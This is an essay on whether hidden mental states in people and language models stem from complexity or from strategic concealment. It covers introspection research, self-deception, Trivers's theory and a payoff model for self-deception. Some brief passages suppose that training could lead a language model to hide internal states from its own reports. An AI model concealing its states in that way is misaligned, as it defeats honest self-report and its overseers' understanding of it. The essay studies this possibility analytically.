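# Why some mental states are hidden from introspection: complexity or strategic concealment

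## What it means for a mental state to be hidden from its owner

People use introspection to learn about their current thoughts, feelings and motives without relying on what an outside observer could see. But they also act on motives they do not recognise, solve problems by steps they cannot describe, and confidently give wrong explanations of their own choices. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also misdescribe their own workings. There are two competing kinds of explanation for why some states are hidden. The complexity account is that the agent lacks the connections, capacity or concepts to represent and describe them. The concealment account is that natural selection, learning or training has favoured keeping them from the part of the agent that reports on its mental states.

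Recognising a face is a good case for the complexity account. A woman spots a former colleague across a crowded station and knows at once who he is. She has no reason to hide from herself how she knew, but if someone asks, she may mention only his glasses and thin face, a description that fits many men she would never confuse with him. The philosopher Polanyi (1962) used the example of recognising a face in *Tacit Knowing* to argue that people know things they cannot tell. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and Polanyi counted even the finished picture as only one clue among others. He also described how the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. It seems unlikely that Fuchs could have listed beforehand what would let him recognise the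 man.

Suppose a man gives to a hospital appeal partly because he wants people to admire him. When asked why he gave, he sincerely says that he only wanted to help. He understands the other motive, since he readily sees it in other donors, but admitting to it would hurt his image. *More than just your name* (2024) notes that most people who can choose between giving publicly and anonymously give publicly, yet the reputational benefit can make a donor look self-serving.

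It is uncertain how common such a motive is. Bekkers and Wiepking (2011), in *A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy*, count reputation among eight main drivers of giving. *Factors impacting effective altruism* cites a meta-analysis in which the feeling of being watched had a small positive effect on helpful behaviour, and a study in which public donations were 25% larger than private ones. Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, report an online experiment with 960 participants in which a sense of being watched raised the amount people gave but not their likelihood of giving. *Green when seen?*, a laboratory study, found no effect. Its participants could donate up to €2 to an environmental organisation, and they gave €0.51 on average when others could observe them and €0.52 when nobody could. Even a large gap between public and private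 giving would show only that an audience affects donors, not whether they know that it does, so the sincere denial in the example is an assumption.

### Four terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers broadly agree that introspection must, at minimum, aim at judgments only about one's own mental states, as they are now or were a moment ago. Introspection must also use a route not open to outside observers, so someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected.

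Some theorists define introspection more loosely. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) count as introspection any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a form it can use to control its ongoing behaviour. This definition usefully covers both natural and artificial minds, but it also covers a person who works out his own motives with the same rough psychology he applies to his neighbours. The narrower definition suits the present question better because much of the evidence concerns whether people and models have any internal access to their own mental states.

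A self-report is what an agent says about its own states, whether or not introspection produced it. It can be right for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) imagine a stranger who walks up to a man, hits him and leaves. The victim will say that he dislikes the stranger and correctly explain why, but a bystander could have said the same about him.

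Confabulation is a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour, produced without access to the real cause. It sometimes occurs after hypnosis. Suppose a hypnotist tells a man to open the window when he hears a bell, and to forget the instruction. When the bell rings, he opens the window and explains that the room was stuffy. He believes this explanation and may have no doubts about it.

A hidden state is an internal state that affects what an agent does but that the agent cannot correctly report. This excludes states that have no effect on behaviour and states that the agent could report but has not been asked about. The definition does not require the state to be conscious, so it can apply to a language model without settling whether the model has experiences.

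### Contents and processes

People are much better at saying what they think and feel than at saying how they came to think or feel it. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people asked for their mother's maiden name answer quickly, but when asked how they found it, they usually say that it just came to them. The name is a content, and retrieving it is a process. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have excellent private knowledge of some contents, including their current sensations and the focus of their attention, but they gathered experiments to argue that people have little or no such access to processes.

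It is easy to mistake a mental content for the process that produced it. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's surname is also a mental content, and how it came to mind is just as obscure.

Feedback rarely corrects the mistake. An insomniac who blames stress can nearly always find some stress in his life. If he sleeps well during his most stressful week of the year, he can decide that the stress exhausted him. Nisbett and Wilson add that people would rather believe they can observe their own minds, because it is frightening to think they can't.

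The woman in the station fits this pattern. She is aware of the content (who the man is) but not the process. The donor is harder to place, because a motive is both a mental state and a cause. He might know that he enjoys admiration but not that the desire for it influenced this gift, or he might not recognise the desire at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers now claim people have privileged knowledge of the causes of their behaviour, so a mistake about what influenced the gift would be unremarkable. Failing to notice the desire itself would be stranger and would call more strongly for a special explanation.

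### From state to report

We can divide reporting a mental state into four steps. First, the state exists. Second, a signal of it reaches a self-monitoring process, which is whatever part of the system keeps track of the rest. Third, that process represents the state in concepts the agent can use. Fourth, the agent gives a report. A man who has skipped lunch may go through all four steps and say that he is hungry. He may also misread the signal and complain that his colleagues are unusually annoying.

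Philosophical work supports the distinction between receiving a signal and having the right concept for it. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne distinguishes singling out an experience from categorising it. A person can pick out a bird against the sky as "that thing there" without recognising it as a bird, and Bayne argues that people may similarly single out their own experiences without knowing what kind of experiences they are. Kammerer and Frankish describe a possible mind that could sort its internal states into "this type" and "that type" without characterising either.

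A failure at any step after the state itself can leave the agent unable to report it. The two accounts explain such failures differently.

| Where reporting fails | Complexity account | Concealment account |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | No pathway carries the information to the self-monitoring process | Something blocks or weakens a signal that could otherwise get through |
| Concept | The state has too many features, or the agent has no concept that fits | The self-monitoring process gives the state a more acceptable description |
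| Report | The agent has too few words, or too little time or memory, to express what it represents | The part that speaks has no access to what another part represents |

In the station, the failure is probably in the signal or the concept. Either the details of facial processing never reach the part of the woman's mind that monitors the rest, or they arrive in a form she has no vocabulary for. Kammerer and Frankish give a clearer example of a missing signal. Humans cannot introspect how much energy a thought uses or when they acquired a particular belief, although an ordinary computer easily tracks its memory use and when each file last changed.

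On the concealment account, the pull of the audience may be blocked from the donor's introspection, or he may feel it and mistake it for enthusiasm for the hospital. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that introspective systems could badly mischaracterise the states they detect, and that some of these errors might be adaptive.

The location of a failure therefore does not reveal its cause. An observer who learns that no signal gets through still has to find out whether the connection was simply never there or whether the agent gained from losing it. Psychologists have drawn much the same line. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, separate motivational limits on self-knowledge from limits that come from the architecture of the mind. Their main motivational case is repression, for which they set demanding conditions:

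- the person has a motive to keep the material out of awareness
- the effort to keep it out is itself unconscious
- the effort succeeds
- the material still exists and still influences the person
- the person could become aware of it if the repressive forces were gone

States that are inaccessible for architectural reasons resemble repressed states only in their continuing influence. No motive keeps them out of awareness, and introspection cannot reach them. Wilson and Dunn reviewed the evidence and found separate support for most of the conditions for repression, but no single study that met them all. They judged plain inaccessibility to be the more pervasive limit. This is a reason for some initial doubt about the concealment account, at least in its Freudian form. But repression is only one version of concealment, and a donor can mislabel his motive without having repressed anything.

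### Lying and self-deception

A liar also misreports his own mind, but his motive isn't hidden from him, because he knows why he gave to the hospital. Of the four steps, the state, the signal and the concept work normally, and he deliberately falsifies the report. He could tell the truth if his listeners paid him enough, whereas the sincere donor could not, because he doesn't know it.

Self-deception is a motivated failure to acknowledge something the agent has the evidence, or the stored information, to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that arise from treating it as lying to oneself. A liar believes one thing and gets his victim to believe the opposite, so a person who lies to himself must believe a claim and its negation at once. He must also carry out a plan to mislead himself without noticing the plan, since the trick will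 not work if he sees through it.

Some philosophers respond by dividing the mind into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived. Others deny that self-deception must be intentional. For example, Allison's daughter is struggling at school. Allison does not want this to be true, and she explains away each bad mark and each worried teacher until she believes that nothing is wrong. She never decided to fool herself. Her false belief eases her fear, and on this view that function explains why she reads the evidence so badly. Alfred Mele, who developed the fullest version of the view, requires roughly that the belief is false, that motivated handling of the evidence produced it, and that the person's own evidence favours the opposite conclusion. He later added that the person must consciously see a significant chance that the belief is wrong.

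Critics reply that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so desire alone cannot explain why bias appears in some cases and not in others. Mele answers that bias depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. People test a claim less strictly when wrongly accepting it would harm them less than wrongly rejecting it. The dispute over intention continues, but the concealment account does not require an intention, only that the failure exists for a reason connected with its benefits.

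### What "strategic" means

A hidden state is strategic if it is hidden because hiding it is advantageous. Nobody has to plan the concealment. Bark-coloured wings, for example, spread among moths because birds ate more of the moths that stood out.

At least three processes can do this kind of selecting. Natural selection can favour minds that hide certain motives from themselves, as the biologist Robert Trivers proposed. Learning can do it within one lifetime. A child who is scolded for admitting to envy and gets a smile for claiming to be happy for her sister may eventually stop noticing the envy. Wilson and Dunn cite some evidence that suppressing unwanted thoughts can become automatic with practice. Training can do the selecting for a language model, if developers reward some descriptions of the model's internal states and penalise others.

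Natural selection favors hiding a state if doing so aids reproduction, learning favors it if the person finds the result rewarding, and training favors it if it raises the score the developers use. A state may therefore stay hidden because hiding it helped a person's ancestors, even if it now makes that person miserable. *Is the Key to Successful Prosocial Nudges Reputation?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by Yale University researchers, takes such a view of generosity, arguing that reputational motives shape people's altruistic preferences largely without their awareness.

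The concealment account requires that the benefit of hiding a mental state help explain why it is hidden. This is much harder to show than the existence of a benefit, because a person may be unable to introspect a motive purely because of how the mind is built and just happen to benefit from being unable to confess it.

### Language models: the basic vocabulary

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. For each word or fragment of a word, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises it layer by layer before producing an output. Engineers sometimes call these numbers "hidden states" whether or not the model can report them, which is a different sense of "hidden" from the one used in this section. Researchers with access to a model can record every activation, which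 nobody can do for every neuron in a human brain, but it is difficult to work out what the activations mean.

One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. For example, researchers might feed a model a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, record the activations, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information related to truth, but the model may not use it. Since a hidden state has to affect behaviour, researchers also need to change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

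Concept injection means adding a pattern that represents a known concept to a model's activations, then asking the model whether it notices anything. To find the pattern for "ocean", researchers can subtract the activations produced by other text from those produced by text about the ocean. The method is useful because researchers know which state is present, since they put it there. But the added pattern can also make the model more likely to talk about the ocean, so a mention of the ocean does not by itself show that the model detected anything.

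Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then reward the answers that people or other models rate highly. Some of those answers may concern the model's own feelings, opinions or reasoning, so post-training can change what a model says about an internal state without making the model any better at detecting that state.

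Fluent talk about an inner life is weak evidence that a model can introspect, partly because models learn from diaries, novels and forum posts in which people describe being anxious, changing their minds or struggling to find a word. A model trained to continue such text can describe anxiety convincingly even if the process that writes the answer receives no information about the model's own activations. People have a milder version of the same problem. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes what. A model's flat denial of any inner life is also weak evidence, since developers can train a model to give that answer and the internet contains many examples of it. Better evidence would be a correct answer about a particular internal state that the model could not have worked out from its training text or the conversation.

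## The complexity account: minds that cannot fully describe themselves

The complexity account rests on four separate arguments. Three concern the mind's wiring, its capacity and its vocabulary. The fourth is that access to a state may never have been useful enough to evolve or be learned. Each argument explains some hidden states better than others.

### Wiring

When someone says "the train is late", a listener understands almost at once. In that time her brain has to pick out the speech sounds, match them to words and work out how the words fit together. She can repeat the message, but she cannot report how she got from the sounds to the meaning, even if she concentrates harder.

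The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained cases like this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) by arguing that perception and language depend on modules, specialised systems that each handle a narrow kind of input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), modules use little information from the rest of the mind, which is why the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The rest of the mind receives a module's result but has little access to its intermediate steps, a feature that Fodor called limited central accessibility. In speech comprehension, the brain probably builds many representations of the sounds, words and grammar, and only the meaning reaches consciousness.

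Modules are also fast. People can repeat speech as they hear it, with a lag of about a quarter of a second, or roughly one syllable. Keeping outside information out of a module helps explain this speed, because the module has less to process. Keeping the intermediate steps inside the module may help too, since the rest of the mind would otherwise have to sort through them.

Fodor's candidates for modules included face recognition. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to recognise faces and leave the rest of their thinking largely intact, which suggests that a separate system recognises faces. If so, the woman in the station is aware that she is seeing her former colleague, but not of the analysis that identified the face.

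Critics such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz argue that perception and language are much less sealed off than Fodor thought. In one experiment, listeners heard sentences with a speech sound missing. Given "the *eel is on the axle", they heard "wheel", and given "the *eel is on the orange", they heard "peel". Their understanding of the whole sentence seems to have shaped what they heard. But this is evidence about what information gets into the speech system, and doesn't show that any more of it gets out. The listener who hears "wheel" cannot introspect the process that supplied the missing sound.

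Fodor himself set a more important limit on the argument when he held that the central systems, which form beliefs and make decisions, are not modular. A donor's desire for admiration presumably belongs to these systems. Later theorists, including Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, argued that reasoning and planning are modular too, which could extend the wiring argument to motives. But they define modules more loosely, so they still need separate evidence that the steps of planning are hidden from the rest of the mind, as those of speech comprehension are.

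### Capacity

A self-model is a system's simplified description of itself, which it uses to predict, control and explain its own behaviour. The self-model has to fit inside the system alongside everything else the system does, which limits how much it can describe.

A system of 20 elements, each either on or off, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. If the system describes itself with five bits, or five yes-or-no answers, it can give only 2⁵ = 32 different reports, so each report covers 32,768 states on average. If all the states are equally likely, the report removes five bits of uncertainty and leaves 15. Even a 19-bit report would cover two states on average. A 20-bit report could describe the system completely, but storing it inside the system would take up all 20 elements.

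People face a far larger mismatch. In *The User Illusion*, the Danish writer Tor Nørretranders wrote that the senses deliver around 12 million bits of information per second, while consciousness can handle about 60. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as information. But even if this ratio is 100 times too high, the senses still deliver 2,000 times as much as consciousness can handle.

One objection is that the count treats every combination of elements as possible. If the 20 elements come in five groups of four, and the elements in each group always switch on and off together, only 32 states ever occur, and five bits describe them perfectly. Brains contain a lot of this redundancy, and an introspective report doesn't need to describe every neuron to be useful.

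Redundancy narrows the gap, but it would have to be extreme to close it. A brain whose activity fell into only as many patterns as its owner could describe could do little. Taking several reports in a row doesn't solve the problem either. Four five-bit reports could cover all 20 elements if the system held still, but a mind keeps changing as it describes itself, and it needs somewhere to store the earlier reports.

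A theorem from the philosophy of physics makes the limit more general. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance.

Breuer's proof starts from the fact that whatever an observer has measured must show up in the observer's own state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* describes the next step, which is to match each set of states the observer might be in with the states of the whole system that are compatible with it. Breuer proved, under reasonable assumptions, that no such matching can distinguish all the states of the whole system from one another.

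Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, points out that in the classical case the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system, so at least two states of the whole must look the same from inside. If five elements of the 20-element system are the observer, the observer cannot distinguish states that differ only in the other 15. Mayburov disputes Breuer's conclusion about quantum measurement, but that disagreement has no obvious bearing on ordinary introspection.

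Breuer's theorem rules out complete self-knowledge for minds, and no amount of extra brain tissue or computing power would provide it. But the theorem guarantees only that some pair of states will be indistinguishable from the inside, and the two might differ by the position of a single molecule. It applies to a thermostat as much as to a person, so it can't explain why people know that they are hungry but not how they recognise a face. It also doesn't limit outsiders, who may be able to measure what the observer inside cannot.

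*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues that any process a system uses to measure something needs more internal parts than the number of bits it takes in. The process therefore cannot take in enough information to count its own parts, let alone work out everything it does. A component that monitors another faces a similar limit, and adding a further monitor still leaves the system's description of itself incomplete. The argument also covers artificial neural networks. A network could produce explanations of its own behaviour, but it would lack full access both to the computations it was explaining and to the ones that produced the explanation.

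Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have self-models, but only rough ones that the systems learn with help from their environment and cannot fully test for themselves. They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which seems too strong. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city but can still show correctly where the station is. Similarly, a man's self-model can be just as incomplete and still correctly represent that he is hungry.

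### Vocabulary

Some information may reach the part of the mind that reports and still be impossible to put into words. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used a tree search to work through possible sequences of moves and a neural network to judge how promising the resulting positions were.

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can follow AlphaGo's search, which amounts to a list of positions. For example, if Black plays here, White has to answer there, and Black then loses the corner. The network's judgement is the more important part of AlphaGo, but it is harder to explain. The network estimates how good a position is, and that estimate depends on an enormous number of earlier games, each of which changed the network slightly, so there is no short list of reasons behind it.

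Human experts seem to work in a similar way. A doctor may be able to explain why a test result rules out one disease, but then say only that she doesn't like the look of the patient. She reached the first judgement in steps, while the second draws on thousands of earlier patients, most of whom she has forgotten.

Kulveit also notes that if people insisted on an explanation, engineers could easily modify AlphaGo to search for a few sequences of moves that agree with the network's estimate. These sequences might persuade a listener, but they would not be the reason for the estimate. People may do much the same when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then find an argument for it. One sign of this is that they keep the conclusion after giving up the argument. For example, a manager might say she rejected a candidate because of a gap in his work history, then learn that he was caring for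 his father, agree that the gap doesn't matter, and still not want to hire him.

New vocabulary can make some hidden states easier to describe. A beginner hears only that a chord sounds tense, but after a year of lessons he can name it and say which note causes the tension. Some hunches like the doctor's will also become describable once someone invents the right terms. Others may not, because a new word picks out a category, and a judgement shaped by thousands of cases may not fit any category closely. The output of modules may also be coarse to begin with. Fodor suggested that visual recognition delivers its results in everyday concepts such as "dog" and "chair", and a richer vocabulary cannot restore detail that never arrived. Researchers who inspect an artificial network face a related problem, because its concepts may not match theirs.

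The doctor can still give an honest and useful self-report. She might say that she cannot explain the feeling, but that she has seen several thousand patients and it has usually been right. Her colleagues then know how far to trust her judgement. If they demanded reasons for every judgement, they would reject some good ones, just as a Go master would play worse if he played only the moves he could justify aloud.

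### No demand

Access to an internal state requires connections in the brain to carry the information, a system to interpret it, and time. We should therefore expect evolution and learning to build access mainly where it helps an agent control its behaviour or communicate with others. For example, someone who notices hunger can look for food, whereas noticing the firing of a particular cell in the retina wouldn't help them do anything useful.

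Nørretranders took the title of his book from computing. Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, used the phrase "user illusion" for the simplified picture of a computer that appears on its screen. Someone who drags a document into a folder sees none of the changes on the disk, and seeing them would not help her organise her work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes consciousness as the brain's user illusion of itself, which lets people manage their own minds without understanding how brains work. Other people use this illusion too, since they deal with someone through what he tells them about himself.

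According to Fields and colleagues, a self-model helps an agent estimate which parts of the world it can control directly, distinguish its own actions from another agent's interference, and tell simple stories about itself and others that make cooperation easier. None of these uses requires much detail, and extra detail may even do harm. Fields and colleagues note that athletes and musicians who reflect on their performance in the middle of it tend to become clumsy.

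In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Timothy Wilson, the psychologist who worked with Nisbett, gives a broader account of the mind along similar lines. He describes an "adaptive unconscious" that sizes up situations, picks out patterns, sets goals and starts actions, all quickly and with little effort. Wilson thinks most of this is hidden because the mind runs more efficiently that way, not because of repression. On his view, people who want to know what they are like should spend less time looking inward and more time watching what they do.

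Many facts hidden from introspection would be extremely useful to know, which is a problem for this argument. An insomniac would benefit from knowing whether stress or coffee is keeping him awake. People stay for years in jobs that make them miserable without working out why. If evolution builds access where it helps, it seems that people should have access to facts like these.

A defender can answer that usefulness isn't enough, because the benefit of access has to justify the resources it takes, and there may be an easier way to get the same benefit. The insomniac can use the outsider's method, giving up coffee for two weeks to see what happens, without any new connections in his brain. This answer is reasonable, but it risks making the argument too flexible, because whenever a state turns out to be hidden, someone can say that access wasn't worth the resources. To explain anything, the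 argument needs an estimate of the benefits and the resources required that doesn't depend on knowing which states people can report. Such estimates are hard to make. Cooperation, for example, looks like a strong reason to have a self-model, but ants and bees cooperate in complicated ways with tiny brains and, as far as anyone knows, without describing themselves to each other.

The argument also resembles the concealment account, since both explain the lack of access by its benefit to the agent. But if there is no demand for access, the agent benefits only by saving the resources needed to build it, and access that required no resources would do no harm. On the concealment account, ignorance is itself an advantage, so the agent would be better off without access even if it required no resources.

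### Turning mindreading on oneself

Psychologists call the ordinary ability to work out what other people think and want "mindreading". Carruthers argues that people learn about their own attitudes in the same way. These attitudes include beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions, but not sensations or mental images.

His theory starts from the idea that the brain broadcasts sensory information, including sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, to many of its systems. One of these is the mindreading system, which evolved to interpret other people. Beliefs and decisions are not sensory, and the brain does not broadcast them. The mindreading system therefore has to infer them from what the person is seeing, feeling, imagining, saying and doing. It works so quickly that the result feels like direct knowledge.

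Suppose a woman thinks, "I'll phone him tonight," and takes this to be a decision. The same words could express a half-hearted wish or be a line from an imagined conversation. On Carruthers's theory, she has to interpret them much as she would if a friend had said them aloud. She usually interprets them correctly because she knows the context and has far more evidence about herself than about her friend.

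The theory would fill the gap Fodor left in the wiring argument. If no pathway carries attitudes to the mindreading system, motives and decisions are hidden by default, and people know them only as well as they can infer them from cues. This also explains why someone can be wrong about his own mind without feeling that he is guessing. Carruthers draws on experiments collected by Nisbett and Wilson and on split-brain studies. Research on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, offers similar evidence.

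Fields and colleagues cite brain-imaging evidence consistent with this view. When asked to describe themselves, people seem to rely largely on brain areas they also use to think about other minds. But this overlap could also arise because people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, in which case knowledge of their own minds would come first.

The main rival to Carruthers's theory is that people have some inner access to their attitudes. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple version, in which a monitoring mechanism copies the content of a belief, such as "it is raining", and adds "I believe that" in front of it. Such a mechanism would be easy to build and could work without any understanding of rain or minds.

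One argument for inner access is that a man lying still in a dark room seems to know what he is thinking, although he has no behavior to interpret. Carruthers can reply that the man can interpret his images and inner speech. But in studies by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, in which a beeper prompts people at random moments to note what was in their minds, some people report definite thoughts without words or images. Carruthers suggests that they interpreted themselves so fast that they noticed only the result. He may be right, but this reply seems to cover anything someone could report.

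Defenders of inner access can also accept nearly all the evidence of error, because most of the mistakes concern the causes of behaviour, not the attitudes themselves. A person might also have inner access to some attitudes and interpret the rest. Carruthers objects that people ought then to be able to tell when they are looking inward and when they are guessing. They seem unable to, since a made-up explanation feels just like a true one. This is a good objection to the view that inner access comes with a recognisable feeling, but it is less effective against Nichols and Stich, whose mechanism need not feel like anything.

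Brain disorders might show whether people use one system to understand both others and themselves. If they do, damage to a person's understanding of others should also damage his knowledge of himself. Nichols and Stich argued that autistic people have trouble understanding other minds but report their own thoughts fairly well. Carruthers interprets the same evidence differently, and the dispute remains open. Even if his theory is only partly right, it supports the complexity account. If people know some of their motives only by interpretation, they will miss some of them even when nothing is concealing them.

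### What compression leaves out

The capacity argument shows that a self-model must leave something out, but not which things. In the earlier system with 20 elements, suppose that element 7 stands for a desire to be admired and element 12 for a desire to help. A monitor that copies elements 1 to 5 misses both. One that copies elements 8 to 12 reports only the desire to help, and one that copies elements 3 to 7 reports only the desire to be admired. All three reports contain five bits and leave out 15.

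If the report included five of the 20 elements at random, it would include the desire to help and omit the desire to be admired about 20% of the time, and do the reverse equally often. A real self-model does not select its contents at random, but the shortage of space does not explain why it favours one motive over the other.

The other arguments help predict which states will be hidden, but the donor's motive isn't obviously one of them. He needs no special vocabulary to say that he wanted people to admire him, and knowing this would help him predict what he will do the next time someone asks for money. Carruthers's theory comes closest to explaining his mistake, since it allows him to misread himself. But he uses the same mindreading system on other donors and easily spots their vanity. Perhaps he misses his own only because he can hear his own kind thoughts and not theirs. If that difference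 in evidence is not enough, the complexity account cannot explain why he misses the unflattering motive and reports the flattering one.

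## The concealment account: minds that keep secrets from themselves to deceive others

A donor who overlooks his own desire for admiration may avoid the discomfort of thinking himself vain, and he can sincerely tell other people that he only wanted to help. Sigmund Freud's theory of repression explains hidden states by the discomfort they would cause, while Robert Trivers explained them by how hiding them affects other people. Most modern versions of the concealment account follow Trivers.

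### Hiding to avoid pain

In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), Freud described a patient he called Elisabeth von R., who had unexplained leg pains. He concluded that she was in love with her brother-in-law. Freud wrote that when her sister died, the thought flashed through Elisabeth's mind that her brother-in-law was now free to marry her. In his account, the thought horrified her and she pushed it out of awareness, but her love for him kept affecting her through the pains. Freud's evidence was his interpretation of what she told him, and Elisabeth protested that he had talked her into it.

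Freud and his daughter Anna described several defences against anxiety, such as denying one's faults, seeing them in other people, and finding good motives for bad behaviour. Later psychologists, following Otto Fenichel, thought these defences protected self-esteem.

Some ordinary forgetting fits this account. *The Elephant in the Brain* (Simler and Hanson, 2018), a book about hidden motives, describes a study in which researchers gave patients a cholesterol test and asked them about it months later. The patients with the worst results were the most likely to misremember them, and they recalled better results than they had received.

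It is unclear why evolution would build a mind that hides bad news from itself to feel better, since a patient with high cholesterol needs to know about it. Simler and Hanson compare this to aiming a hair dryer at the thermostat to warm yourself in winter, which raises the reading but leaves the house cold.

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) argues that if bad news causes more distress than is useful, natural selection should reduce the distress and leave the news accurate. He gives the example of a man who checks his thermometer every morning and always dresses too warmly. The man could alter the thermometer to show 70°F when it is really 65°F, or he could change his rule about when to put on a sweater. If he alters the thermometer, he will also make mistakes about everything else he uses it for. On a night when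 it is 30°F, it will read 35°F, and he will leave his potted plants outside to freeze.

Discomfort may explain why some people learn to repress things, even if it doesn't explain why natural selection would favour minds that do so. People can learn a habit that harms them if it brings quick relief. A man who leaves his bills unopened, for example, feels better each time, and the debt collectors only arrive months later.

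### Hiding from an audience

Trivers proposed a different benefit in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often gain by deceiving each other, he reasoned, natural selection should make them good at spotting deception. This should favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception through subtle signs. Trivers distanced himself from Freud, writing on his page at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, where he was a fellow in 2008, that Freud's theory of self-deception had no firm scientific foundation.

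The economist Thomas Schelling had already shown, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that ignorance can be an advantage when people's interests partly conflict. Simler and Hanson give the example of a kidnapping victim who would rather not see his kidnapper's face, because a kidnapper who thinks the victim could identify him is less likely to let him go. The danger comes from what the kidnapper believes, so the victim could safely sneak a look if no one ever found out.

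Ignorance therefore helps only if someone else can tell, at least roughly, what a person knows. A hurricane does the same damage whether or not anyone believes it is coming, but other people watch faces, compare what someone says today with what he said last month, and adjust their behaviour. Because an audience can respond to the belief itself, changing the rule for acting on it may not be enough, so Pinker's thermometer argument does not refute Trivers. Pinker accepts self-deception as an adaptation for deceiving an audience, but not for making people happier or more motivated.

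William von Hippel and Trivers developed the theory in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries by other researchers, including Pinker's. Their argument has four main premises:

- **Deception pays.** People can gain resources, partners and allies by getting others to believe something false.
- **Liars leak signs.** A person who knows he is lying may look nervous, control his voice and gestures too tightly, or struggle to keep his story straight.
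- **Ignorance removes the signs.** Someone who believes his own story has no secret to guard and no second version of events to remember.
- **The mind can keep the truth elsewhere or never gather it.** A person may store a fact where his conscious mind cannot reach it, or avoid finding it out.

In *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers says that mental effort is probably the most important sign of lying between strangers. A liar has to invent a story, check that it fits what the listener already knows, and remember it afterwards. Someone who has come to believe the story can simply answer questions.

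Avoiding the truth can be very easy. Suppose a man selling his car hears a faint knocking from the engine. If he takes it to a garage, he may learn that the engine is failing, and he would have to lie to buyers to hide it. If he turns up the radio instead, he can sincerely tell them that the car has never given him trouble.

### When self-deception pays

We can combine these premises into a simple condition. Suppose a man gains G if other people believe a false claim and loses L if they catch him. If he knows that the claim is false, they catch him with probability p₁. If he believes it himself, they catch him with probability p₂, but acting on the false belief costs him C. His average result is:

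- (1 − p₁)G − p₁L if he lies knowingly
- (1 − p₂)G − p₂L − C if he deceives himself

Self-deception gives the better result when

(p₁ − p₂)(G + L) > C.

The left side is the reduction in the risk of detection multiplied by the sum of the gain and the penalty, because someone who escapes detection wins the gain and avoids the penalty.

With the invented values p₁ = 0.40, p₂ = 0.25, G = 10 and L = 20, the left side is (p₁ − p₂)(G + L) = 0.15 × 30 = 4.5. Self-deception is therefore better than a knowing lie if the harm from the false belief is less than 4.5.

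The man could also tell the truth. If honesty neither gains nor loses him anything, it beats a knowing lie, which has an average result of 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 20 = −2. Self-deception brings him 2.5 minus C, the harm from the false belief, so it beats honesty only if C is below 2.5. If C is between 2.5 and 4.5, self-deception is better than a knowing lie, but honesty is best.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that people may punish a sincere mistake less severely than a lie. If the penalty falls from 20 to 10 for someone who believed what he said, the expected value of self-deception is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, minus the cost of the false belief, C. Self-deception is then better than a knowing lie if C is below 7, and better than honesty if C is below 5.

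The condition also implies that some people have no use for self-deception. If listeners catch a skilled liar no more often than a sincere speaker, p₁ equals p₂ and he gains nothing from believing his own lies. The same is true of someone whose thoughts nobody asks about.

### Do liars give themselves away?

The theory needs p₁ to be noticeably higher than p₂, but people are bad at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled many experiments and found that people correctly sort lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognized 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

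If a self-deceived speaker looks exactly like an honest one, these figures suggest that believing his own story would lower his risk from 47% to 39%. With the same invented gain and penalty, self-deception would then beat a knowing lie only if C were below 0.08 × 30 = 2.4, a little over half the earlier figure.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments make detection artificially hard. Participants usually watch strangers tell lies that matter little to the liar, and they cannot ask questions. In ordinary life, a wife who suspects her husband of lying can ask him again the next day, and she knows how he behaves when he is telling the truth. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves p₁ unknown, because nobody can count the lies that go unnoticed in ordinary life.

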